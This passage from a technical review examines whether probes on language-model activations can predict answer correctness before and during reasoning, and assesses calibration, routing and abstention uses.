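We can hold difficulty fixed by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Kirin (2026) did this in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, using a model that runs its layers four times for every token. The probe used activations from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles, before the model had stated an answer. Across questions, simple facts about the puzzle together with the model's token probabilities predicted success about as well as the activations. Within a question, the probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of pairs, which difficulty can't explain. The same test on GSM8K was inconclusive, partly because the model was right about 95% of the time.

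This test can't be applied to a question-only probe, because the probe gives every answer to a question the same score. The alternative is to keep the question fixed and change the model.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a target model would answer correctly, using either the target's own activations or those of another model that had read the same question. The main models were Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. On full test sets, probes on another model's activations usually worked about as well as probes on the target's own. But any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a probe on Gemma's activations could predict Llama's success by predicting Gemma's.

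The group then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On three factual datasets, the target model's own activations now beat the other models' activations by 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC, averaged over layers. This advantage was absent in early layers and grew with depth, as one would expect if it came from recalling facts. On MATH, the target's own activations did slightly worse, by 0.004 to 0.011. On GSM1K, a set of about 1,000 school-level problems, other models' activations did better at most layers, although each pair of models had only 142 to 216 problems to test on. Small neural networks used as probes showed the same pattern as linear probes.

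The test is, if anything, biased towards finding private knowledge. If Gemma's activations contained a signal about Gemma's own chances, a probe that used it to predict Llama's success would be systematically wrong on questions that only one of the two models answers correctly. A probe on Llama's own activations would then look better by comparison. No such gap appeared on mathematics, which makes the negative result more convincing.

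This result and the finding that a success probe predicts success better than human difficulty does would both follow if the probe measures how hard a problem is for language models in general. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced the questions to their nouns and names, much of the predictive power remained on factual questions and on MATH, but not on GSM1K, where the structure of the problem seems to matter more. But their models were all general-purpose, and a model specialized in mathematics might differ more from other models.

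Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, reached a similar conclusion by retraining whole models to predict success on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. Llama3-70B predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's with 78.2%. These accuracies are weaker evidence than they look, because Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would be about as accurate.

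Another useful comparison would combine difficulty for humans, predicted answer length and a strong text-based assessor's prediction in one predictor, then measure how much adding the activations improves it. An improvement would rule out those particular explanations, though the activations might still contain only a better estimate of general difficulty.

Changing the answer format would test the model's ability more directly. Mehrafarin and Konstas found that writing out the working can let a model solve most of the GSM8K problems it fails without it. A researcher could record each problem's activation twice, once with a prompt that tells the model to answer immediately and once with a prompt that allows working. If the probe tracks the model's chance of success, the change in its score between the two prompts should predict which problems the model solves only with working. Text features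 and human difficulty would serve as baselines, since some kinds of problem benefit more from working than others.

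## Does more reasoning make success harder to predict from the question?

More reasoning may make success harder to predict from the question, but the evidence comes mainly from one model, and the headline figures overstate the effect. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B, the average AUROC of their linear probes fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Most of that fall comes from a set of 30 contest problems. Probe performance also fell clearly in a much larger test on AMC problems, but a predictor that uses only the words of the question declined about as much, so the outcomes themselves probably became harder to predict.

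### One model at three levels of effort

GPT-OSS-20B is an open reasoning model with three effort settings, which the user chooses in the instructions before the question. The model's weights are the same at every setting, but it writes much more before answering at higher settings. Judging by the output costs that Lugoloobi and colleagues report, high effort uses about 10 times as many tokens as low effort on MATH and about 25 times as many on AIME 2025.

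The group trained separate probes for each setting. The AUROCs below are means over MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of MATH solved (Maj@5) | 0.866 | 0.914 | 0.920 |
| AUROC, linear probe | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, small neural network | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Correlation with AMC success rate, linear probe | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Correlation with AMC success rate, small neural network | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

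The linear probe predicts the model's success less accurately as the model gets better at mathematics. The neural network's AUROC at high effort suggests that the signal is still there in a form that a weighted sum can't capture, but its correlation on AMC suggests that the signal has mostly gone. Lugoloobi and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

### Two failures out of thirty

The next table shows each dataset separately. The standard errors in brackets are estimated from each AUROC and the numbers of solved and missed problems. The published mean does not include AMC.

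| Test set | Low | Medium | High | Missed at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.848 (0.01) | 0.842 (0.01) | 0.855 (0.01) | 400 of 5,000 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 (0.02) | 0.660 (0.03) | 0.680 (0.03) | 74 of 1,319 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.731 (0.10) | 0.600 (0.13) | 0.375 (0.22) | 2 of 30 |
| AMC | 0.793 (0.01) | 0.735 (0.01) | 0.691 (0.01) | 485 of 2,975 |

AUROC does not fall on MATH as reasoning effort increases. AIME accounts for about four fifths of the fall in the mean, but at high effort the model missed only two of the 30 AIME problems. The probe correctly ranked 21 of the 56 possible pairs of one solved and one missed problem, an AUROC of 0.375. Another table in the same paper gives 0.286 for what appears to be the same probe and test. With so few missed problems, neither score is reliably different from chance, or even from the 0.731 at low effort.

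Without AIME, the mean falls from 0.81 to 0.75, then rises to 0.77. With AIME, the fall of 0.145 between low and high effort is less than twice its standard error of about 0.08. The published average therefore doesn't establish a steady decline.

The AMC results are much stronger evidence. The probe's AUROC falls by 0.10, about seven standard errors, and it falls at both steps. The drop on GSM8K is also probably real, but wrong reference answers may explain it. Of the 74 GSM8K problems that the model missed at high effort, about 29 were missed by every model and setting that the group compared, including models that solved over 94% of the set. If some of these problems have wrong reference answers, no probe could foresee those failures, and they would make up a larger share of all failures as the model improves.

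### Does the signal become non-linear?

At high effort, the neural network's mean score appears to recover, reaching 0.76 against 0.64 for the linear probe, but this comes entirely from the same two AIME failures. The network scored 0.858 on AIME, which means it ranked about 48 of the 56 pairs correctly. It did worse than the linear probe on the other two datasets, scoring 0.823 against 0.855 on MATH and 0.610 against 0.680 on GSM8K. These larger datasets show no sign of a signal that only a non-linear probe can detect.

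Misprints also make the comparison harder. The paper lists the network's MATH score at medium effort as 0.25, but the score would have to be about 0.82 to give the published mean of 0.67. On AMC, the paper reports the same AUROCs to three decimals for the network and the linear probe at all three settings, which is probably another copying error.

The network's correlation of 0.11 on AMC at high effort is poor evidence that the signal disappears, because the linear probe reaches 0.40 on the same problems. The network had 256 hidden units and took activations with 2,880 components as input, so it had to fit more than 700,000 weights to 640 training problems. It also did worse than the linear probe at low effort, with 0.44 against 0.58. Overfitting could explain both results. It remains unclear whether a non-linear probe would help at high effort, and a fair test would need far more training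 problems.

### How chance limits every predictor

AUROC can fall even if the activations contain just as much information, because noise in the sampled answers limits the AUROC that even a perfect predictor can reach.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 problems once each, with a 0.9 probability of solving each problem in one half and a 0.6 probability for each in the other half. A predictor assigns every problem its exact probability.

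1. Of the 500 easier problems, the model solves 450 and misses 50. Of the 500 harder ones, it solves 300 and misses 200.
2. The 750 solved and 250 missed problems form 187,500 pairs.
3. The predictor ranks a pair correctly when the solved problem is an easier one and the missed problem a harder one. There are 450 × 200 = 90,000 such pairs.
4. When both problems come from the same half, the predictor gives them the same score. There are 450 × 50 + 300 × 200 = 82,500 of these ties, and each counts as half.
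5. AUROC is (90,000 + 41,250) / 187,500 = 0.70.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, notes that with one answer per problem, a question-only predictor can do no better than rank problems by their true probability of success.

Now suppose that at low effort the model solves the harder half with probability 0.1, and that more reasoning raises this to 0.6. The best possible AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.70, even for a predictor given the exact success probability of every problem, because the two halves now have more similar probabilities. Majority voting makes the outcome less random. If at least three of five answers must be right, the best possible AUROC with more reasoning rises from 0.70 to 0.78.

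More reasoning seems to help most on hard problems. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a test of GPT-OSS-20B on 160 puzzles that ask for the best explanation of a set of observations. High reasoning effort raised accuracy from 53.8% to 69.2% on the third of the puzzles that people found hardest, but did not significantly improve it on the easiest third.

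The text baselines on AMC support the same conclusion. TF-IDF doesn't use the activations, but its AUROC also falls, from 0.692 at low effort to 0.649 and then 0.625 at high effort. Under the normal approximation used earlier for transfer, its separation between solved and missed problems shrinks by 36% from low to high effort, compared with 39% for the linear probe. If the main change were in how the network represents its chance of success, there would be little reason to expect TF-IDF to lose nearly as much separation as the probe. This comparison doesn't rule out some loss of information in the activations as well.

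Ties may explain most of the drop in the AMC correlations. With five samples, a problem with a true success rate of 0.9 scores five out of five 59% of the time, which ties it with problems that the model never misses. More problems share that top score as accuracy rises. The limit of 0.64 given earlier for high effort comes from the formula √(3p(1 − p)), where p is the share of problems solved. The model solves 60% of AMC problems at low effort and 78% at medium, which gives limits of 0.85 and 0.72. The linear probe's correlation is 68%, 69% and 63% of the limit at low, medium and high effort, so it hardly declines relative to the limit. This correction is rough because the formula assumes that the model always or never solves each problem, and real success rates are less extreme.

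The low-effort and high-effort activations come from the same questions and the same weights, with different instructions about effort. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could train a probe on low-effort activations to predict high-effort success. If it did as well as a probe trained on high-effort activations, the change in outcomes would be enough to explain the decline.

### Greedy decoding and unfinished computation

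Greedy decoding removes the limit that sampling places on prediction. The prompt and the weights determine the outcome before the model generates any text, so every problem has a success probability of 0 or 1, and a predictor with full knowledge would have an AUROC of 1.

The activation at the end of the prompt contains only the result of processing the question, so the outcome may not be readable from it. Whether the model will make an arithmetic slip 4,000 tokens later, and then correct it, may depend on computation the network hasn't done yet. Running the model to the end would reveal the outcome, but the purpose of the probe is to predict it beforehand.

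This could cause a real decline in predictability as reasoning effort rises, separate from the effect of sampling. When a model writes thousands of tokens before answering, far more of the computation that decides the answer happens after the question's activation than when it answers at once. The GPT-OSS experiment can't test this because its labels come from sampled answers at every setting.

### Does the length of the reasoning explain the decline?

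Lugoloobi and colleagues offer another partial explanation for why the probes get worse as reasoning effort increases. On AMC problems, the length of GPT-OSS's answers is more strongly linked to human difficulty at higher effort. They argue that reasoning length increasingly follows human difficulty rather than the model's own risk of failure.

The correlations don't support the second half of that argument, because the link between length and failure also grows stronger with effort. The model may well spend thousands of tokens on a problem that is hard for students and then solve it. But the group read the activation before the model generated any tokens, so the length of the answer can't have degraded it. Length could matter only if the activation already contained information that predicted it.

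The activations of reasoning models do seem to contain a forecast of how long the reasoning will be. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a linear probe on the question's activations predicts the number of reasoning tokens, mostly in models based on Qwen, and that changing the size of certain direction vectors changes that number. If success probes rely partly on this forecast, success should be easier to predict at high effort, because length and failure are more strongly linked there. On AMC, success was instead harder to predict at high effort.

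The growing link with human difficulty may also be specific to competition mathematics. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, the number of tokens GPT-OSS-20B wrote correlated with human response time at 0.34 under low effort and 0.30 under high effort, and the difference was not significant. But response time is a different measure of difficulty, and the study's 160 items are too few to detect a small change.

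### Other reasoning models

Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that success was harder to predict for DeepSeek's reasoning version of Qwen2.5-7B than for the mathematics and general instruction-trained versions. Probes for the reasoning version scored 0.10 to 0.14 lower on MATH and GSM8K. Higher accuracy can't explain the drop on GSM8K, because the reasoning version solved fewer of those problems than the mathematics version (88.4% against 94.5%).

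Sampling noise doesn't seem to explain the drop on MATH either. Bulut used a public collection of 256 answers by the same DeepSeek model to each of 128 MATH problems, and scored each answer by the share of the other 255 answers to that problem that were correct. This share is close to the true success rate, and it gave an AUROC of 0.981. Most of the failures came from only 22 problems, and the linear probe's AUROC of 0.739 is for a different selection of MATH problems with majority-vote labels. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the DeepSeek model's success depends strongly on the problem in a way the linear probe mostly misses. Long reasoning doesn't always cause such a drop, since the AUROC for GPT-OSS on MATH was 0.855 at high effort.

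In *Stop Before You Fail*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers to predict whether GPT-OSS-20B and three other reasoning models would solve a problem with greedy decoding. The classifiers used the activation at the last input token and were 97 to 99% accurate. The result held when the researchers tuned the classifiers on separate validation data.

Those figures come from about 120 problems in four competitions. The test set is a fifth of these, or 24 problems, so 98% accuracy means less than one mistake per test. GPT-OSS solved 74.6% of the full set, which leaves only about 30 failures for both training and testing. The contests also differ in difficulty and style, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may partly reflect how hard a question is. Recognising the contest would be enough for 98% accuracy only if a model solved nearly all of some contests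 and almost nothing in others. Greedy labels may have helped, but Lugoloobi's group found AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.86 with the same model on the larger datasets. The 98% result is so far above these that it needs testing on thousands of problems. The experiment also doesn't compare effort levels.

Bulut varied the amount of reasoning, using two small models and 89 MATH problems of intermediate difficulty. On a subset that excluded problems solved almost immediately, Ministral-3 3B solved none with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 79% with a limit of 8,192. Gemma-4 E4B solved 10 to 12% at every token limit. Bulut then tried to predict which problems each model would solve with a limit of 16,384 tokens, using only the problem's official difficulty level, its topic and simple counts from its text. On held-out problems, the AUROC was 1.0 for Gemma but only about 0.7 for Ministral. Success was harder to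 predict for the model that benefited from more reasoning, which is consistent with the ceiling argument, although there were at most 17 test problems for each model.

Lugoloobi's probes use only activations from before the model starts writing. Information about the problem fading while the model writes therefore can't directly cause the decline in their performance, though Bulut interprets the decline that way.

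Differences between models that appear during reasoning may not be detectable from the prompt. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) compares reasoning-trained models with matched instruction-trained ones. On harder programming problems, the reasoning models' activations followed more direct paths during generation, after a correction for answer length. Linear probes on the prompt did not show the same difference between the two groups. In mathematics, the relationship between difficulty and these paths was weaker but still present.

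## Does correctness become easier to read while the model works?

Correctness probably becomes easier to predict while the model works, and the best scores come once it has written an answer. It is less clear how much a question-only probe misses. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 probe activations from the model's working or its answer, but their main results don't report how the same probe scores on the same problems at the end of the question.

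### Forecasting and checking

If success depends on steps the model hasn't taken yet, a probe should predict correctness better once the model has taken some of them. Suppose every problem in a set needs ten steps, the model gets each step wrong 5% of the time, and any error makes the final answer wrong.

1. The model solves 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, of the problems. Every problem has the same chance of success, so the best possible question-only AUROC is 0.5.
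2. After five steps, 77% of the attempts contain no slip. A probe that detects slips perfectly gives these attempts a high score and the rest a low one.
3. All the attempts that will succeed have a high score. Of those that will fail, 56% have already slipped and have a low score. The other 44% will slip later, so for now they tie with the successes.
4. With each tie counting as half, AUROC is 0.56 + 0.22 = 0.78. After the tenth step it is 1.

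A fair test on a real model would train the same kind of probe at each position, using the same problems, generated answers and labels. It would also need a predictor that uses only the text written so far, because an error such as "half of 48 is 22" can be detected without activations.

The test should also stop before the model states an answer. While the model is still working out how many clips Natalia sold in May, the probe has to predict whether the total will be right. Once the model has written 72, the probe only has to check that answer, which is probably easier because a wrong answer may look implausible. The two tasks overlap in reasoning models, which often reach an answer, question it and start again. A probe applied halfway through can then predict whether the final answer will be right by checking an earlier one.

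### Intermediate answers in reasoning models

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied the intermediate answers that reasoning models reach. They used QwQ-32B and five DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH, AIME and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles.

The group split each chain of thought into chunks, starting a new one at phrases such as "wait" or "double-check". Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then found the answer in each chunk and graded it. The probe used the last layer's activation at the chunk's final token. The model had normally stated its answer by then, so the probe was mainly checking an answer already given.

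The group trained linear probes and small neural networks, then chose the smallest of the ten that had the highest validation accuracy. They chose a linear probe for 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. This method favours small probes, but a linear probe still had to do nearly as well as the best network to be chosen.

For DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on KnowLogic, although the paper's text describes all its scores as above 0.7, which doesn't match the KnowLogic figure. Probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH, scoring 0.80 when trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH, and 0.83 when trained on MATH and tested on GSM8K.

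A linear probe trained on intermediate answers to MATH problems also seems to have transferred well in DeepSeek's Qwen 7B model, scoring 0.86 on GSM8K, compared with 0.515 for Lugoloobi and colleagues' question-only probe. The 0.86 is somewhat uncertain because the tables for the other models repeat the Llama model's in-distribution scores, probably through a copying error. The transfer scores, including the 0.86, differ between models, so they are more likely to be genuine.

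A probe could score well on intermediate answers by detecting how difficult each problem is, without distinguishing between answers to the same problem. The Llama model's MATH test set has 3,380 answers to only 491 problems. A comparison within each problem, like Kirin's, would test whether the probe detects more than difficulty.

Zhang and colleagues also tested earlier positions. For the Llama model on MATH, they trained a probe on activations at the ends of paragraphs within a chunk to predict whether the next answer would be correct. Its accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through the chunk, 69% halfway, 74% near the end and 79% at its peak. About 77% of the answers in the training data were correct, so always guessing "correct" would probably have matched or beaten the probe at most positions. AUROC, which such guessing can't improve, also rose towards the answer.

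These results show that the next answer becomes easier to predict as the model gets closer to it. But most chunks begin after the model has already given an answer, since it wrote about six answers per problem. If it has just reached 72 and begins the next chunk with "let me double-check", the next answer will probably be 72 again. The signal early in a chunk may therefore come partly from the model checking its previous answer.

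The group also compared the Llama reasoning model with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has not had the same training in long reasoning. Probes on the instruct model did much worse on MATH, even when the reasoning model's probes were tested only on final answers. The group suggests that training on long chains of thought may strengthen the model's representation of correctness. The amount of probe training data could also explain the gap. The instruct model produced one answer per problem, which gave at most about 1,000 training activations, compared with 6,259 from the reasoning model. Repeating the comparison with equal numbers of activations would test this explanation.

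### Forecasting a single addition

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied predictions made much closer to the answer. They gave the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B sums such as 327 + 471 and recorded its activations at the equals sign, when the text contains both numbers but no result.

Gemma got about 1% of these sums wrong, and the hundreds digit was wrong in all but one of the 3,329 errors. Sun and colleagues therefore trained probes to predict both the hundreds digit that Gemma was about to write and the correct one. They used 800 sums, about half of which Gemma had got wrong.

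The probe labelled linear, which computes one weighted sum whose value has to equal the digit, failed at every layer. A small neural network and a logistic probe both found the model's digit about 92% of the time in the last layers and the correct digit more than 90% of the time. The logistic probe computes a separate weighted sum for each digit and picks the digit with the largest sum.

The logistic probe is also linear in the activations, so the first probe's failure doesn't mean the digits need a non-linear probe. In the later layers, the activations for different digits form a rough circle. No single direction orders these points from 0 to 9, but a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. A probe that measured the angle around the circle did about as well as the neural network.

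Correctness may still be non-linear when both digits are easy to find. Suppose the activation is the sum of one part that depends on the model's digit a and another that depends on the correct digit b. Any weighted sum then has the form f(a) + g(b). To separate right from wrong with a threshold t, it would have to satisfy four conditions:

- f(5) + g(5) > t and f(6) + g(6) > t, because these answers are right.
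- f(5) + g(6) < t and f(6) + g(5) < t, because these are wrong.

Adding the first pair gives f(5) + f(6) + g(5) + g(6) > 2t, but adding the second pair gives f(5) + f(6) + g(5) + g(6) < 2t, a contradiction. Two linear probes can still find the digits separately, and comparing their outputs then shows whether the answer will be right.

Sun and colleagues used this comparison as one of five error detectors. Most were over 90% accurate on a balanced test, where guessing would score 50%. None was a single weighted sum trained to separate right answers from wrong ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether a correctness direction exists at the equals sign.

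The group prefers the explanation that the activations contain partial, noisy information about the result, which a probe can sometimes use better than the model's own output layer does. Alternatively, the probes may find the two numbers and do the addition themselves. The evidence against this is that a neural network could already recover the digits of both numbers with 88 to 100% accuracy at layer 5 of 26, whereas probes could find the correct result only in much later layers.

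The same method works inside written solutions. The group took GSM8K problems that need only addition, replaced their numbers with random three-digit ones, and asked Gemma to write each step as an equation. On 685 steps, detectors at the equals sign were 80 to 90% accurate in the last layers. Some of that accuracy could come from the steps' positions, because the group used the first equation from each fully correct solution but the first wrong equation from each of the others, which may come later. Detectors trained on isolated sums could not have learned this cue, and they were still about 85% accurate. When Gemma wrote its working as ordinary text, the best detector's accuracy fell to 72%.

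Predicting whether a single addition will be correct is very different from predicting whether the whole solution will be. Gemma got 94.1% of its well-formed equations right but solved only 29.6% of the problems. With 94.1% accuracy per addition, even five additions would all be right 74% of the time, so most failures must have had causes other than wrong sums, such as malformed equations or a bad plan, which a detector at the equals sign can't predict.

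### Following one probe from the question into the reasoning

Of the four studies, *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) comes closest to the fair test. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues computed a probe's score at every token of the prompt and the chain of thought, and they call the resulting curve a probe trajectory. They tested seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters: DeepSeek's Llama 8B, four Qwen3 models and two Gemma 4 models.

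The probe combines all the tokens so far. At each of several layers l, a small neural network φ transforms every activation h into a shorter vector. The probe then keeps the largest value that each component has reached:

u(t) = max over i ≤ t of φ(hᵢ), and s(t) = w · u(t) + b

A final weighted sum combines the scores s(t) from all the layers. The components of u(t) can only grow, but the score can rise or fall because w has both positive and negative weights. Combining tokens matters because a single-token probe's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. On the group's other task, predicting harmful responses, the same type of probe had an average AUROC of 0.72 with only the last token and 0.91 with an average over all tokens.

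The group trained the mathematics probe on ProcessBench, a set of worked solutions in which annotators had marked errors. They put each solution in a fixed prompt asking whether it contained an error. The probe therefore learned to check finished solutions, and the group used it to predict whether answers to GSM8K and MATH problems would be correct. Even given the whole chain of thought, its AUROC was only 0.66 to 0.76 on MATH and 0.31 to 0.76 on GSM8K.

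A similar probe for harmful responses scored 0.82 to 0.97 on WildGuardTest. Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that mathematical correctness is harder to find in the activations than harmfulness. That may be true, but the harmfulness probe had an advantage because it was trained on the training half of the same collection it was tested on. On a different collection, Aegis, its AUROC was between 0.31 and 0.88, about as low and as variable as the mathematics scores. The Gemma models were the weakest on unfamiliar data for both mathematics and harmfulness. Grading also lowered at least one score, because DeepSeek's model often gave GSM8K answers in a format that the grader didn't accept.

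The end of the prompt is the part of each trajectory that matters for comparison with question-only probes. The group plots average scores separately for problems with right and wrong final answers, and the two curves begin to diverge where the prompt ends and the reasoning begins, as one would expect if the outcome depended on the working. But one can't calculate an AUROC for the prompt from these averages. The probe was also trained to find errors in worked solutions, and a question contains no solution to check, so a probe trained on question activations could do better at that position.

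The group also trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict the outcome from features of the whole trajectory, such as its slope and how often it crosses its own mean. On MATH, the forests improved on the original probe by an average of 0.063 when tested on branches of mathematics missing from their training data. The most useful features for mathematics measured how much the score fluctuated, while the score's final value mattered most for harmfulness.

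With these features, the predictions in mathematics were nearly at their best after only 5% of the chain of thought. The remaining 95% may still be informative, for two reasons. Some of the features describe the scores over the prompt, so part of the early performance may come from the question alone. Also, 5% of a long chain is more tokens than 5% of a short one, so features such as the number of peaks can reveal how long the chain will be, and long chains more often end in wrong answers. When the group measured progress in tokens instead, AUROC was still rising after 4,000 tokens.

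### Changes between layers, and transfer from reasoning to facts

Simple probes may score low partly because they use so little of the activations. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) compares a linear probe at one layer with methods that follow an activation from layer to layer. The experiment tests only the checking of supplied answers. A model processes a question together with each of several answers, and a detector picks the answer with the highest score. The questions cover science, everyday reasoning and the academic subjects in MMLU, but the experiment includes no dedicated mathematics dataset.

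One detector uses the displacement, which is what each layer adds to the residual stream:

d(t, l) = h(t, l + 1) − h(t, l)

Here t is the token and l is the layer. If an activation goes from (5, 1) to (5, 3), the displacement is (0, 2). The subtraction removes the constant 5, which might only identify the word. A recurrent network processes the displacements for every token and layer. The paper's full detector also uses two limited descriptions of the activations themselves. The first is which of 128 learned regions the answer's last token falls in, and the second is the direction of the activations at six layers, without their length.

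For Llama 3.1 8B, the linear probe picked the right answer 59.5% of the time, averaged over six training sets and eight test sets. The displacement detector reached 64.7% and the full detector 73.1%. Picking the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability gave 55.1%. Chance accuracy is between 20% and 50%, depending on the number of answers.

The next table separates tests on the training benchmark from transfer tests. The first two columns are averages calculated from the published scores. The other columns show results for detectors trained on reasoning and tested on facts. In the FACTOR sets, each wrong answer changes one fact in a correct passage. VitaminC tests claims against a piece of evidence.

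| Detector | Same benchmark | Other reasoning benchmarks | FACTOR-wiki | FACTOR-news | FACTOR-expert | VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 76.1% | 57.2% | 30.0% | 31.2% | 55.5% | 62.3% |
| Displacement | 77.3% | 62.9% | 39.4% | 44.9% | 50.8% | 57.6% |
| Full detector | 81.9% | 71.8% | 51.9% | 58.2% | 69.5% | 67.1% |

The full detector leads the linear probe by about 6 points on the training benchmark and 15 on other reasoning benchmarks, so its advantage is mostly in transfer. The displacement detector has a smaller lead, which may not come from the displacements, because that detector also uses more tokens, more layers and a non-linear network, any of which could help.

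The same pattern holds on factual tests. On FACTOR-wiki and FACTOR-news, the linear probe scores barely above the 25% chance level, while the full detector scores more than 50%. So when a linear probe fails to transfer, as it did from trivia to word problems, the two subjects may still share a usable signal. The detector is less impressive at finding factual errors, because the model's own probabilities do better on all three FACTOR sets, at 58 to 75%. The VitaminC scores are also closer to chance than they look. The paper gives chance as 25%, but 54% of a sample of VitaminC's candidate answers fall in the larger class, which implies about two candidates per question and a chance level near 46%.

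### Comparing positions across studies

Scores from separate studies can't replace a direct comparison of positions. Lugoloobi and colleagues' question-only probes on DeepSeek's Qwen 7B had AUROCs of 0.739 on MATH and 0.640 on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues' probes on intermediate answers from DeepSeek's Llama 8B scored 0.84 on MATH and 0.82 on GSM8K. The intermediate-answer probes scored 0.10 to 0.18 higher, as expected, but the studies used different models and labels. The question-only probes predicted Maj@5, while the intermediate-answer probes predicted whether a single answer the model had already written was correct.

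The other comparison on MATH shows no improvement. Chrabąszcz and colleagues' probes had access to the entire chain of thought and scored 0.66 to 0.76, about the same as the question-only probe on DeepSeek's Qwen 7B. A likely reason is that the question-only probe was trained on the model's own successes and failures, while the chain-of-thought probes were trained on annotated solutions. Well-matched training data may improve a probe as much as access to thousands of tokens of working.

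The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that activations contain information about a particular step or answer around the time the model writes it. It doesn't show that the absence of steps not yet written explains why question-only probes did worse on AMC problems at high reasoning effort.

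## Are the predictions good enough to act on?

Question-only predictions can help an operator decide which model should attempt a problem. But for a strong model, such as one that solves 92% of problems, most predicted failures are problems it would have solved, even with a good probe. Lugoloobi and colleagues report savings of up to 70% from choosing between models, though most of that comes from finding one cheaper model that is almost as accurate overall.

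### From AUROC to warnings

Suppose a model solves 920 of 1,000 problems, and an operator wants a warning before the other 80. The operator will accept false warnings on 10% of the problems the model would solve, or 92 problems. We compare a probe with an AUROC of 0.64, the average for GPT-OSS at high effort, with one at 0.84, about what probes reach on MATH. As before, we assume normally distributed scores with equal spread for solved and failed problems.

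1. The formula AUROC = Φ(s/√2), run backwards, gives the gap s between the two groups' average scores. It is 0.51 standard deviations for the weaker probe and 1.41 for the stronger one.
2. A threshold that flags 10% of the solved problems lies 1.28 standard deviations below their average.
3. For the weaker probe, that is still 0.77 below the average of the failures, so only 22% of failures get a warning. For the stronger probe, it is slightly above their average, and 55% get one.

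| | AUROC 0.64 | AUROC 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught, out of 80 | 18 | 44 |
| False warnings | 92 | 92 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 16% | 32% |
| Accuracy on problems with no warning | 93.0% | 95.8% |

Random warnings at the same rate would catch 8 failures. If each warning sends the problem to a person who can solve it, the warnings are worthwhile when the person's time per problem costs less than 16% of the value of catching a failure, or less than 32% with the better probe.

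The model's high success rate is a large part of why the warnings are hard to act on. If the model solved only half of a set of 1,000 problems, the weaker probe would catch 110 of the 500 failures and give 50 false warnings, so 69% of its warnings would be right.

### Calibration

The operator in this example chose a threshold by its rate of false warnings, but other decisions need the probability itself. A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the model succeeds, so that the model solves about 80% of the problems given a probability of 0.8. A calibrated predictor may still be unable to rank problems. The model here solves about 92% of the problems, so a predictor that gave every problem a probability of 0.92 would be calibrated.

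Lugoloobi and colleagues use Platt scaling to turn a probe's raw score s into a probability σ(as + b), with a and b fitted on held-out problems. As long as a is positive, this leaves the ranking of problems unchanged. But the probabilities can be inaccurate on problems outside the held-out set.

In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes work when only the language of the question changes. They translated 3,000 MATH problems into nine languages and trained linear probes to predict success rates. Qwen3-4B, one of the models they tested, solved 72% of the problems in English and 15% in Swahili. A probe trained on English had an average AUROC of 0.729 in the other nine languages, not far below the 0.758 of probes trained in each language. Its expected calibration error, the average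 gap between predicted and actual success rates across ten ranges of probability, was 0.125, compared with 0.031 for the same-language probes. Training on the same number of problems spread over all ten languages reduced the error to 0.043.

Changing the language degraded the probe's ranking of problems less than it degraded the probabilities. The same was true in moving from trivia to arithmetic, where a threshold set on trivia failed. An operator who moves a probe to a new kind of problem needs to check the threshold on a graded sample of those problems.

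An operator can avoid relying on probabilities by fixing the share of problems that get a warning. *Knowing When to Quit* sets its threshold so that a chosen share of held-out problems score below it. On test problems, the actual share differed from the target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average. This method needs only a good ranking, but it doesn't help the operator choose that share, and a shift in all the scores would change the share of problems that get a warning.

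### Declining to answer

The same paper tests abstention, in which a system declines to answer problems it will probably get wrong. Its question-only probe, a small neural network, did better than asking the model whether it could answer correctly. The paper compares this probe with the version mentioned earlier, which can stop an answer partway through.

On OlympiadBench, Phi-3 solved 16% of the problems and Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 43%. When each system answered only the most promising tenth of the problems, the best question-only method raised accuracy to 34% for Phi-3 and 69% for Qwen. Letting the systems stop partway through an answer raised accuracy to 64% for Phi-3 and 91% for Qwen. Under the normal approximation, these results correspond to an AUROC of about 0.67 for both models with the question-only method and about 0.84 with stopping. These values are close to those of the two probes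 in the example above.

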